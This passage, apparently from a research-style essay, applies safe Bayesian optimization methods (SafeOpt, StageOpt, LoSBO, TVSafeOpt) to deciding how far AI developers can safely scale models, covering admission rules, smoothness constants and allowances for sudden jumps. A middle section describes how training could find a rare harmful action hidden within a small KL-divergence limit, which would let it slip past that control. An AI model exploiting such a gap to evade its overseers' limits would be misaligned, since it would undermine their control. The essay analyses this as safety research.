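| 6 | 64× | 2.5 | 5.7× | Yes |
| 8 | 256× | 1.5 | 2.8× | No |
| 10 | 1,024× | 0.5 | 1.4× | No |

Every model in the table passes a bare threshold test, in which the developer checks only that the lower bound is above zero. Models keep passing this test until *x* = 11. Between 7 and 11, each pass seems to permit another fourfold step, but it doesn't show that the next model will be safe, because the test covers only the model the developer has just built. The admission rule applies to the model the developer wants to build next.

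The developer in the table would be lucky, because it would pass at 10 and go on to 12, exactly on the edge of the safe range. A developer whose models fell on odd numbers would pass at 11 and then build a model at 13, where true safety is −0.5. Its tests would probably catch the problem, but only after it had built the model.

The gap is wider if safety falls faster. At a drop of 0.8 per doubling, still within the assumed limit of 1, the true value at *x* = 6 is 1.2 and the lower bound is 0.7, so the model passes the bare test. The next model, at *x* = 8, has a true safety of −0.4. Under the admission rule, the developer would have stopped at 6, because 0.7 is well short of the required 2.

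The fixed step is also smaller than necessary at the start, when the margin is large. The rule would have allowed a 45-fold scale-up at that point, though few people would want to trust an assumed *L* that far. Near the edge, the same step is too large. Testing at every doubling requires a lower bound of only 1, which extends the certified range from *x* = 7 to *x* = 9. After that, the steps have to shrink again.

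Shrinking the steps is awkward in practice because developers train models in discrete sizes, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023. A developer that could only quadruple would be stuck at 8, like the operator whose dial stopped only at multiples of 4. Developers can take shorter steps by testing partway through a training run, but Anthropic warned that an unfinished model may seem weaker than it is because it has not been through all its fine-tuning.

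Some rules do account for future risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, commits its signatories to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. This is closer to the admission rule than a bare threshold test is, although the Code doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how much a model's risk might change in that time.

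### Changing behaviour a little at a time

Besides changing the amount of compute, a developer can let the same model work for longer without supervision or release it to more people. The developer can also limit how far a new version's behaviour departs from the old one's.

In a 2022 discussion of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay listing reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, one commenter objected that many of the essay's points assumed an AI would have to do something drastic and entirely unlike its training. The commenter argued that it would be much safer to raise the stakes, the length of tasks and the AI's autonomy slightly each time, so that the system never had to generalize far beyond what it had already done. Each system could also help people supervise its successor before the successor had any power.

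Another commenter replied that some abilities emerge abruptly, so developers cannot increase them gradually. The first commenter accepted that this sometimes happens, but maintained that gradual deployment was still much safer than using a model for something high-stakes and unprecedented. Developers could make gradual deployment more cautious by slowly increasing either the amount of work an AI does without close supervision or the KL-divergence between the new policy and one known to be safe.

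A policy, in this sense, is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its actions. KL-divergence measures how far one such set is from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σₐ π_new(a) · log( π_new(a) / π_old(a) )

The sum runs over all actions *a*, and *π(a)* is the probability of choosing *a*. The result is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to actions that the old one rarely took. This looks like a natural distance for safe exploration, since a known-safe policy would be the seed and each increase in the permitted divergence would be a step.

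The second commenter agreed that gradual deployment would be safer where possible, but doubted that this limit would work. The limit might protect against random changes but not against an optimizer, because every safe policy might have an unsafe policy close to it. The danger could lie in a small part of the system's behaviour and barely affect the total.

Suppose a new version behaves exactly like the old one except in one situation out of every 10,000. In that situation, it always takes a harmful action that the old version would have taken once in a million times. The average divergence is 0.0001 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.0014. Shifting one evenly balanced choice from 50 percent to 52.6 percent in every situation would use up as much of the allowed divergence. A random change of this size would almost certainly be harmless. But training favors whatever scores well, so it may find the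 harmful action if that action scores well.

The objection seems right about average divergence, but it does not apply to every limit on distance. Prinster and colleagues' method limits how many times more likely the new version can be to give any particular answer. With a limit of ten, the probability of the harmful action in the example could rise only from one in a million to one in 100,000. The same limit would slow the learning of any useful ability that the old version showed equally rarely. The protection also weakens over repeated updates if a developer compares each version only with the one before. After six tenfold increases, a one-in-a-million action could become a certainty, unless someone measured the harm along the way and tightened the limit.

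A third participant asked what anyone could accomplish by scaling in such careful stages before a less careful company caused a disaster. The first commenter listed safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. This problem doesn't arise in safe exploration, because only the operator controls the settings.

OpenAI has adopted a similar approach, iterative deployment, as one of its principles. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, the company explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that, in that case, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In terms of the dial, releasing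 one model provides the measurement that justifies releasing the next.

OpenAI says explicitly that the argument depends on continuity, the kind of assumption that the Lipschitz constant makes precise. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes the passage and disputes the assumption, because he expects abrupt changes that make earlier precautions useless. He still supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers use it partly to find out when to stop. SafeOpt's measurements likewise help with safety only if a bad one can rule out the next step. A developer that learned from every release but always went on to the next would have no such rule.

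### Where the parts fit badly

Scaling mostly goes in one direction. SafeOpt can return to any setting in its safe set, and the setting it recommends may lie well inside that set, as the gentler drone controllers did. AI models generally become more useful and less safe as they scale, so the most useful certified model will nearly always be the largest. The developer therefore has a constant incentive to work right next to the edge of the safe set, where its safety margin is thinnest. It can go back to an older model, but that does not necessarily undo the effects the newer one has already had.

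Developers also tend to change several things at once. Suppose that safety is 6 − 0.5*x* − *a*, where *a* is the model's autonomy on some invented scale. A model at *x* = 8 with no autonomy has a safety of 2. Raising *x* to 10 lowers safety to 1, and raising *a* to 2 instead lowers it to 0, so either change alone is acceptable. Making both changes lowers it to −1. An algorithm could handle this by adding the two distances. The combined move has a length of 4, so with *L* = 1 it would need a lower bound of 4, instead of the 2 needed for either change alone. A developer that released a larger model with new tools and longer tasks would therefore need much more margin than one that changed a single thing.

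OpenAI now separates some of these changes. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), use by the company's own employees, and external release. OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next one. This lets capability rise while access to the outside world stays low. But the company also has to judge correctly how much access a model has. OpenAI learned from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

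A finished model becomes more capable as people find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods, so *x* can rise without the developer deciding to raise it. A model tested at *x* = 8 may be at 9 some months later. METR quotes Anthropic's 2025 rule, which counted such gains in calendar time because the company had no way to measure them more precisely. If the developer still believes the model is at 8 and takes a fourfold step, the new model will be at 11 instead of 10.

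The safety function itself changes too, whereas SafeOpt assumes a fixed function that the algorithm has to discover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the people who build and govern AI can change the size of the risk, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the running example, better safeguards that added 1 to safety everywhere would extend the range of certified fourfold steps from 7 to 9 without any exploration.

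Safety can also fall. If somebody found a new way around a model's safeguards that reduced safety by 1.5 units, a model at *x* = 10 would drop from 1 to −0.5. SafeOpt has no rule for withdrawing a certificate, so an unmodified version would still treat that model as safe. A developer therefore needs to test again after such a discovery, even if it has not scaled.

Developers also revise the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously as a reason to require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it changed this to a checkpoint that called only for further evaluation, because it had concluded that the abilities it had described did not warrant the stronger safeguards. The revision may well have been correct, but StageOpt's theorem concerns a threshold that the user fixes in advance. Users who lower the threshold when they get close to it no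 longer have a guarantee about the original one.

SafeOpt often stays inside its current safe set and keeps measuring its expanders until it has enough evidence to move outward. Developers could copy this more closely than their testing schedules suggest. A developer at *x* = 8 has a true margin of 2 but can show only 1.5. If better tests removed the error, it could show the full 2, which would certify the fourfold step to 10. At 10 the true margin is only 1, so no amount of testing would justify another fourfold step. The developer would have to take shorter steps or strengthen its safeguards.

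Anthropic has recently both learned more about its existing safeguards and improved them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it met a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. With this method, the company can learn more about its current margin without a stronger model.

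The Straits Times reports that the company also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90. Amodei said the company would extend the postponement if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

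## Whether the smoothness constant can be known

The operator of the dial assumed that safety falls by at most 1 for each unit she turns it. She was assuming both that the rate of change has a limit and that the limit is no higher than 1. With a first lower bound of 5.5, she can move 5.5 units if the limit is 1, 2.75 if it is 2, and 0.055 if it is 100. If she knows only that a limit exists, she can't certify any step, because however short the step is, the limit might be high enough for safety to fall below the threshold on the way.

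Researchers who design these algorithms accept this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown system, and then assumes a known numerical bound on how complicated that system is. The important question is where that bound could come from.

### The two numbers a user has to supply

StageOpt's theorem needs two constants, the Lipschitz constant *L* and the norm bound *B*. A wrong *B* makes the lower bounds wrong, because *B* is part of the formula for the confidence factor *βₜ*. With the inputs used earlier, *βₜ* is 3.1 if *B* is 1 and 12.1 if *B* is 10. A user who enters 1 when *B* is actually 10 gets intervals about a quarter of the correct width.

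*L* is easy to picture as the steepest slope of the safety function. *B* is harder. The functions that a kernel can build are weighted sums of bumps centred on various settings, and the norm comes from the weights:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The norm grows with the height of the function and with how sharply it bends. Suppose a function must equal 1 at one setting and −1 at another, and *k(x, x)* is 1. If the settings are far apart, with a kernel value of 0.1 between them, the norm must be at least about 1.5. If they are close, with a kernel value of 0.8, it must be at least about 3.2. A function that equals 1 at both close settings can have a norm as low as 1.05.

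A bound on the norm also limits how much the function can change between two settings:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

For the close pair, this gives 3.2 × 0.63, or 2, which equals the drop from 1 to −1. Some newer algorithms use this inequality and need no separate *L*. But knowing *L* does not give a value for *B*, because a function with a modest slope can have a sharp corner, which is not possible for any function with a finite norm under a smooth kernel.

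### What happens when the norm bound is wrong

Most implementations avoid the problem by setting *βₜ* to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test how this affects safety, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function. The failure probability *δ* was 1 percent for every algorithm that used one. Final performance is the value of the algorithm's final preferred setting as a share of the best possible value, with both measured from the threshold.

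| Algorithm | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant factor of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
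| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The averages understate the risk of the shortcuts for a real user, who has only one unknown function. With a norm bound of 2.5, SafeOpt was unsafe in fewer than 1 percent of runs overall, which seems to meet the target, but on the worst function it was unsafe in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, where the theorem would allow about 100. With the constant factor of 2, the worst function had 2,862 unsafe runs.

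Guessing a high value for the smoothness constant is safe but often useless. Even with the correct bound, almost a third of runs never started exploring, and with a bound twice as high, two thirds never did. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot tell what a cautious guess would be, because nobody has a sense of how large the constant is in a real problem.

Mathematicians have several exact expressions for the norm. One treats it as a kind of energy that rises with the function's high-frequency content, which is useful for intuition. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these expressions and found none that lets an engineer derive an upper bound from ordinary knowledge of a machine. Some of the expressions give estimates from sampled values, but these are only lower bounds, because the function may vary more sharply between the samples.

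Users also can't tune the constant by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial and any crash during tuning counts as a failure. Fiedler and colleagues accept that constants have often worked in robotics, but they object that a team that found its constant by crashing a few times has not solved the problem SafeOpt was meant to solve.

### Relying on the slope alone

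LoSBO, which stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, drops the norm from the safety rule. After a reading *y* at setting *x*, it admits a new setting *x′* if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. This is the rule that the operator of the dial followed. LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but uses it only to choose which safe setting to measure next. A bad kernel or a badly chosen *βₜ* can therefore waste trials but cannot make one unsafe, and users can adjust *βₜ* freely while the algorithm runs. If *L* and *E* are valid bounds, no trial is ever unsafe. This is stronger than SafeOpt's guarantee, which allows a small probability of failure.

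In exchange, LoSBO has no theorem about how much of the safe region it will find. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore in some odd cases, but none came up in their experiments.

LoSBO does at least as well as every version of SafeOpt on every measure in the table above, but the researchers set *L* for both algorithms by calculating the steepest slope of each function from the function itself and adding 10 percent. No real user would have that value, so the results show that the slope is enough if someone knows it, but leave open whether anyone knows it in practice.

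*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024) suggests that engineers could derive *L* from physics or detailed simulations. That seems reasonable for a machine, since control engineers have worked with limits on slopes for decades. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), Menn and other researchers used the Lipschitz approach in 2024 to tune a car's steering controller. The review cautions that finding an upper bound on *L* "is not trivial" in practice.

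Others object more strongly. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, call estimating the Lipschitz constant "a delicate problem in itself", and in a later paper the same group considers it about as hard as estimating the norm. If so, LoSBO replaces one unknown number with another, though engineers can at least interpret the new one.

Measuring the slope during exploration gives only a rough lower bound on *L*. The operator reads 6 at 0 and 3.25 at 5.5, an average slope of 0.5. She can infer that *L* isn't much below 0.5, but she still doesn't know how steep the function gets elsewhere. To find out, she would have to try settings there, which she isn't allowed to do until she knows *L*.

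The steepest part may also be where she hasn't been. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe regions, and give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number *a* at each time step. If *a* is 0.9999, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If *a* is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. Someone who had tried only values up to 0.999 would have seen a distance of practically zero every time and concluded that the system hardly responds to *a*.

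### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* learns the norm bound while exploring. It first trains a small neural network to predict a function's norm, using SafeOpt runs on artificial functions whose norms are known. It then generates random functions that pass through the readings so far, averages their norms, adds a margin for sampling error, and requires the network's estimate to be at least that large. The guarantee assumes that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the real function's norm.

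The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues improves on this and comes with a proof of safety. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, ranks them by norm, and takes a value near the top of the ranking as its bound. The bound was too low for only two of 200 test functions with known norms. On another function, with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when its bound was set to 1 and was too cautious to find the best setting when its bound was set to 25. The new algorithm found the best setting and stayed safe. It also tuned a real pendulum controller for 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

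The algorithm estimates one norm for the whole range of settings and separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. Without the local estimates, sharp changes in the function in a distant unsafe region would make the bound needlessly high everywhere.

The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's, though. With the paper's settings, the bound has to cover the true norm with a probability of at least 90 percent and the confidence intervals have to hold with a probability of 99 percent, which multiply to about 89 percent. The proof also assumes that the norm of the real function behaves like one more draw from the pool that produced the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody can sample from the pool the real function came from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. Users no longer have to guess a bound on the norm, but they have to trust that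 the artificial functions resemble the real one.

This probably explains why recent papers still use the older assumption. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) takes the norm bound as an input, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm is known. Work on estimating the norm continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

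### Accepting some unsafe trials

Users who can tolerate a few failures don't need a smoothness constant. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that assumes nothing about the safety function. The user instead picks the fraction of trials that may be unsafe, which must be above zero. A user who picks 10 percent for a run of 50 trials accepts up to five unsafe ones.

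The algorithm keeps a running score of how far it has exceeded its allowance of unsafe trials. An unsafe trial raises the score, and a safe one normally lowers it a little. The score sets the width of the confidence intervals. At a score of zero, the algorithm adds no margin to its best prediction. At 0.5 the interval extends 0.67 standard deviations either way, and at 0.95 it extends 1.96. At 1 the interval is infinitely wide, so the algorithm tries only the original safe seed until the score falls. When measurements of safety are noisy, a more cautious version keeps the failure rate under the limit with a probability that the user chooses.

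This method suits problems in which an unsafe trial is a nuisance, such as a dropped radio connection, but it is a poor fit for frontier scaling. The guarantee limits how often trials are unsafe, not how bad they are, and the algorithm learns to be careful from the unsafe trials themselves. The method also needs many trials. If a developer stopped to test only seven times, it would have to accept a failure rate of at least one in seven for the method to allow even one unsafe model.

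### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

AI developers rely on smoothness too, and Google DeepMind says so more explicitly than most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists "approximate continuity" among its five core assumptions, meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large sudden jumps relative to those inputs.

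The assumption limits how fast capability can rise per unit of input, but not per month. Google DeepMind thinks AI systems might automate AI research and set off a rapid acceleration. That would look like a jump when plotted against time, but the automated research would itself be an enormous increase in input, so capability could still rise smoothly relative to input.

Safe exploration also measures change by distance moved, so a smoothness assumption should take this form. In Anthropic's example, doubling the speed of progress doubled the distance covered in six months. If safety fell by 0.5 per doubling of effective compute, the fall over six months would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. The fall per doubling would still be 0.5, so a developer could still use it to plan a step.

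Google DeepMind uses the assumption to justify testing its safety methods step by step and preparing only for the capabilities that might arrive over the next several scale-ups. It does not need every increase to be predictable. Sudden improvements are acceptable under three conditions:

- They are not too large. A model does not go in a single jump from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
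- They are not too frequent. Surprises are rare enough that developers can deal with each one at a reasonable cost.
- They are not too general. An improvement is confined to a narrow skill, so weaknesses in other skills still stand in the way of causing harm in the real world.

None of these conditions gives a value for *L*. A Lipschitz constant is a change divided by a distance, and the condition on size leaves both vague. It doesn't specify how much more compute or research separates the two models, and capability can change a lot without going all the way from "completely incapable" to "reliably capable". On Anthropic's 2023 test, a model that passed none of the five tasks had a margin of 0.5. If its successor passed four, the margin would be −0.3. Four out of five is arguably not yet reliable, so the condition could permit a single step that crosses the alarm threshold.

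Google DeepMind reasonably replies that the most serious harms require an AI to carry out complex plans, and an unreliable system would fail somewhere along the way. Real danger may therefore begin well after a model starts passing tests. This suggests that the margin is large, but a developer would still need to know how quickly the next step could use it up.

The other two conditions depart further from safe exploration. StageOpt checks each danger separately, so a sudden improvement in one narrow skill is enough to invalidate its certificate, even if little else has changed. The theorem also does not allow for occasional surprises. Limiting how often they happen is closer to Zhang and colleagues' approach, which also tolerates a certain rate of failure but lets the user set that rate as a number.

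The paper does contain a qualitative version of the admission rule, which is that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins. On the dial, less predictability corresponds to a larger *L*, so a step of the same length needs a larger margin. Google DeepMind adds that adequate protection would become impractical if progress were completely unpredictable. Similarly, most SafeOpt runs never started when the norm bound was too high.

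### What a constant for AI would require

To estimate *L* for frontier models, researchers would first need a safety score that is comparable across models, which would require giving each model the same test and making an equal effort to draw out its abilities. They would need a separate score for each danger, since skill at cyberattacks and skill at biology may not grow at the same rate. Because the continuity assumption has three inputs, they would also need a way to combine compute, research effort and data into a single distance. Effective compute leaves out data and captures research effort only through better algorithms.

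Estimating the constant would also require many models close together and much better measurements. Take two models that are two doublings apart, with a true slope of 0.5 per doubling and tests accurate to within 0.5. The true difference in safety is 1, but the measured difference could be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the estimated slope could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With models eight doublings apart, the estimate would fall between about 0.38 and 0.63, but it would only be an average. A fall of 3.5 within one doubling, followed by almost no change over the other seven, could produce the same two readings as a steady decline. To estimate the slope to within 0.1 for models one doubling apart, the tests would have to be ten times more accurate.

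Even perfect data would give only the steepest slope seen so far. An engineer can often use physics to limit how steep the rest could be, but AI developers have no comparable theory. Google DeepMind considers its evidence for continuity fairly strong, yet advises caution because no theory rules out sudden gains.

Developers could try to fill the gap statistically, as Tokmak and colleagues do. They would replace the random functions with records of how each of many abilities has grown with scale, and assume that the next dangerous ability will grow like another draw from that collection. With the settings of the 2025 paper, the theorem requires at least 64 functions. Researchers could probably find 64 ordinary skills with long enough records. But it is doubtful that the ability to plan a cyberattack grows in the same way as arithmetic or translation, and far fewer records exist for dangerous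 abilities.

A developer trying to estimate *L* also faces the difficulty the operator had when she tried to measure it on the dial. The most useful data would come from models near the edge of what safeguards can handle, and a developer should not build those until it knows how large a step is safe. A company behind the frontier could get some of this data by testing a competitor's stronger models, but the leading company has only its own earlier models, which cover the part of the curve it has already passed.

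## What a jump does to the guarantee

Suppose the operator's limit holds everywhere on the dial except at *x* = 9, where safety suddenly drops by 2. True safety is 6 − 0.5*x* below 9 and 4 − 0.5*x* from 9 onwards. It falls from 1.5 to −0.5 at the drop, so the safe range ends at 9 instead of 12. No value of *L* fits this function, because a fall of 2 over an arbitrarily short distance is steeper than any limit she could set.

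StageOpt's theorem excludes such functions by assumption. The calculations with jumps below extend the running example and the StageOpt proof, and are not from a published paper.

### Where the proof uses smoothness

The operator doesn't know about the drop, and her first three readings are the same as before. At 8.25, true safety is 1.875 and her lower bound is 1.375, so the admission rule certifies every setting up to 9.625. She moves to 9.625, where true safety is −0.81.

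The proof that certified settings are safe consists of three inequalities. For *x* = 8.25 and *x′* = 9.625, they come out like this:

| Inequality | Reason for expecting it | With numbers | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h ≤ ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) | The admission rule | 0 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L · d(x, x′) | The lower bound is below the true value | 0 ≤ 0.5 | Yes |
| g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) | The Lipschitz assumption | 0.5 ≤ −0.81 | No |

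The last line is the only step in the safety proof by Sui and colleagues that uses the Lipschitz constant. Only that step failed, since the operator's instrument was accurate and she followed the rule. A StageOpt user who set the failure probability *δ* to one in a million would also have no protection against the drop, because *δ* only covers misleading measurements.

The operator can see the problem from her reading at 9.625. Safety there is at most −0.31, so it fell by at least 1.69 between 8.25 and 9.625, while the assumed limit allowed a fall of only 1.375. But the admission rule doesn't check for this contradiction. The lower bound at 8.25 is still 1.375, which is enough to certify 9.625, so an operator who followed the rule exactly would keep a setting in her safe set that she had just found to be unsafe.

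A drop of 1.5 would be harder to recognize. It would also take her to an unsafe value, −0.31, but allowing for possible errors in both readings, the true drop could be as small as 1.19. That is within the limit, so her data would still fit *L* = 1 even though she had crossed the threshold.

The same drop of 2 does no harm if it comes early. With the drop at 3, her first step takes her to 5.5, where safety is 1.25. The rule had allowed for a fall of 5.5, and the actual fall was 4.75. Her later steps are shorter because the readings are lower, and she approaches 7 without crossing the new edge at 8. A long step can absorb a jump if the assumed limit is well above the true slope, but the short steps near the edge leave little room for one.

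StageOpt also relies on smoothness through the norm bound *B* behind its confidence intervals. The closer two settings are, the higher the norm a function needs to fall by 2 between them. With a kernel value of 0.99 the norm must be at least 14, and at 0.9999 it must be at least 141. A function that jumps down by 2 therefore exceeds every finite bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt stays safe without a Lipschitz constant *L* if it admits only settings whose own lower bound clears the threshold, but the proof needs the norm bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover a jump either. LoSBO drops the norm bound but is still vulnerable to jumps because it relies entirely on *L*.

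*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) points out that in a discontinuous system, a slight change to a controller can produce drastically different behaviour. It therefore assumes that both the system and the controllers it considers are Lipschitz continuous.

Engineers nevertheless often meet discontinuities, because many machines are either stable or unstable. *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (2022) notes that performance may change steeply or abruptly at the border between stable and unstable settings. In its example, a Gaussian process fits the function poorly near the border, and the search gives low priority to the best setting. That error only lowers performance, but a smooth model could just as easily err in the other direction and predict that settings past a sudden drop will perform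 about as well as those before it.

One way to deal with such cliffs is to let the machine crash. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) describes a method for tuning a jumping robot that learns from crashes, even though a crashed trial returns no data except that it crashed. The method estimated the robot's limit, which was unknown before the experiments, at about 112 amperes. This approach works if the operator can repair the robot.

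### Adding an allowance for jumps

An operator who can't afford a crash could subtract something extra from every certificate. Suppose she knows that jumps within a single step never add up to more than *J*. Safety at *x′* is then at least *g(x)* − *L* · *d(x, x′)* − *J*, and the rule becomes

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) − J ≥ h

The proof still works with *J* subtracted in each line. Earlier steps don't require further subtractions, because each new reading already reflects any jump that has happened. The function may therefore contain many jumps, as long as the jumps within any single step add up to no more than *J*.

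With *J* = 2, her first step takes her to 3.5 instead of 5.5. The next ones take her to 5.25, 6.125 and 6.5625, and she approaches 7, where the allowance uses up her entire lower bound of 2. She never reaches the drop at 9, but she also gives up the safe stretch between 7 and 9. If the drop did not exist, she would give up everything between 7 and 11 to guard against it.

The allowance does not shrink with the length of the step. Under the ordinary rule, an operator with any margin can certify a short enough step. At *x* = 8 her lower bound is 1.5, so with *J* = 2 she cannot certify a move of even a thousandth of a unit. If she can't put any limit on the size of a jump, she can't certify any step from any setting, however large her margin.

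With an allowance of 2, a developer has to stop taking fixed steps much earlier. If it quadruples its effective compute each time, it needs a lower bound of 4 instead of 2, so it has to stop quadrupling after *x* = 3 instead of *x* = 7.

Finding *J* is as hard as finding *L*. Most safety scores have a natural maximum, which limits the size of a jump, but that limit is rarely small enough to help. On Anthropic's 2023 test with five tasks, the margin can only lie between 0.5 and −0.5, so no jump can exceed 1. But an allowance of 1 is larger than any possible margin and would forbid every step. To certify any step, the developer would have to claim that no single step could let the model complete more than two additional tasks. Google DeepMind's condition that sudden improvements must not be too large is a similar claim without a number.

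Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, use a rule of the same form for a different problem, in which the safety function changes over time. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, admits a setting only if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h

where *L(t)* is the most that any safety function can change between one round and the next. The user has to supply these limits in advance. Under the usual assumptions about noise and the norm, every setting in the safe set is then safe in every round, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

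The allowance in TVSafeOpt also applies to a setting that the algorithm never leaves. Suppose a setting's safety has a lower bound of 1.375 and can change by up to 0.5 a round. Without a new measurement, the bound falls to 0.875 after one round and 0.375 after two. That is less than the 0.5 allowance for the next round, so the setting leaves the safe set. TVSafeOpt's certificates therefore expire unless the algorithm renews them, whereas SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate. If the safe set becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops.

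Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on artificial functions, where it compared well with SafeOpt on safety and performance, and on a realistic model of gas compressors. They also considered a method that restarts exploration from a trusted backup whenever an alarm goes off, but objected that the alarm may not be reliable while the system is changing. TVSafeOpt doesn't need to detect changes because the user specifies in advance how large they could be. A developer could use the same approach for a jump it expected and could bound, such as the arrival of a known new tool, but the approach would fail if the jump were larger than the bound.

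### Jumps that arrive at random

A developer might not know the largest possible jump but still have some idea of how often jumps happen. The simplest model gives them a constant rate *λ* per doubling of effective compute, independent of what came before. The chance of meeting at least one jump over *D* doublings is then

1 − exp(−λD)

With *λ* = 0.05 and *D* = 10, this is 39 percent, regardless of step length. Five fourfold steps with a 9.5 percent chance each, ten doublings with 4.9 percent each, and a hundred steps of a tenth of a doubling with 0.5 percent each all compound to 39 percent. If every step also carried a fixed risk, taking more, shorter steps would increase the total risk.

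Short steps limit how far the developer overshoots. With the drop of 2 at *x* = 9, a developer taking steps of four doublings discovers the drop at 12, where safety is −2. With steps of two it discovers the drop at 10, where safety is −1, and with steps of one or less, at 9, where safety is −0.5. Shorter steps also let the developer find out sooner, before it has built other things on top of the unsafe model. But no step is short enough to keep safety above −0.5 after the drop, because the margin just before it was only 1.5.

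A margin would have protected the developer. If it had never gone past 8, a single drop of 2 anywhere along the way would have left it at or above the threshold. A developer who worries about jumps should therefore care more about where it stops than about how small its steps are. It still needs small steps, because a wide margin doesn't help if the developer crosses it in a single step.

The allowance *J* and the rate *λ* can be combined. Suppose jumps arrive at 0.05 per doubling and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so most are small but a few are large. An operator who picks an allowance accepts the risk that a jump will exceed it. The table leaves out the small chance that two jumps fall within one step.

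| Allowance J | Exploration halts near | Effective compute there | Chance of a jump larger than J on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2,048× | 42% |
| 1 | 9 | 512× | 15% |
| 2 | 7 | 128× | 4.6% |
| 3 | 5 | 32× | 1.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 8× | 0.3% |

This restores a guarantee of sorts. The total failure probability is at most the figure in the last column plus the *δ* for measurement errors. This bound overstates the danger, because a jump larger than the allowance doesn't always cross the threshold. Each extra unit of allowance reduces the allowed scale-up by two doublings, or a factor of four in effective compute. That amount is specific to the running example, but some such trade-off will exist wherever safety falls as models scale.

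Nobody has a reliable value for *λ*, and a record without jumps is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a developer has gone through ten doublings without a jump. A rate of 0.3 per doubling would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time, so the developer can't rule that rate out with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the next fourfold step would have a 45 percent chance of meeting a jump. To show with the same confidence that the chance of a jump over the next ten doublings was below 5 percent, the developer would need a record of about 584 doublings without one, which no company will ever have. The developer could instead pool the records of many separate skills, provided that dangerous skills jump as often as ordinary ones.

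The constant rate is also a simplifying assumption. Real jumps might cluster, for instance after a new training method, and then a period without jumps would be even weaker evidence about what comes next.

### What exactly jumps

So far the drop has been a sudden fall in the safety function with no stated cause. The cause determines whether a developer's tests would show the jump and whether a more cautious rule would have prevented the harm.

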